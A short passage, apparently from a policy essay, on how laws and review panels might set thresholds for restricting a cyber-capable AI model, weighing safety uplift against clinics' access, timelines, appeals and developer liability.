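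Political aims and technical thresholds are hard to separate. Testers might find that a model raises the share of novices who can complete an attack from 1% to 10%. Whether that increase justifies denying the model to thousands of clinics depends on how much people value safety and access. A legislature that asks only for "reasonable safety" leaves this choice to unelected experts. It should at least specify which harms count, which existing tools to compare the model with, and how much weight to give the people who lose access.

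Time is also short. If three bodies each took six weeks in turn, the process would take more than four months, about as long as leading open-weight models may take to catch up in hacking ability. The aim and the threshold therefore have to be set before the model exists. Appeals can begin after a restriction takes effect, with urgent cases decided in days. While a clinic waits for a decision, the developer could still scan the clinic's code on its behalf.

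A developer could fairly complain if the panel made it give access to a customer who then carried out an attack. The law could protect the developer from liability for that customer's actions, unless the developer had withheld evidence from the panel or ignored signs of misuse afterwards.
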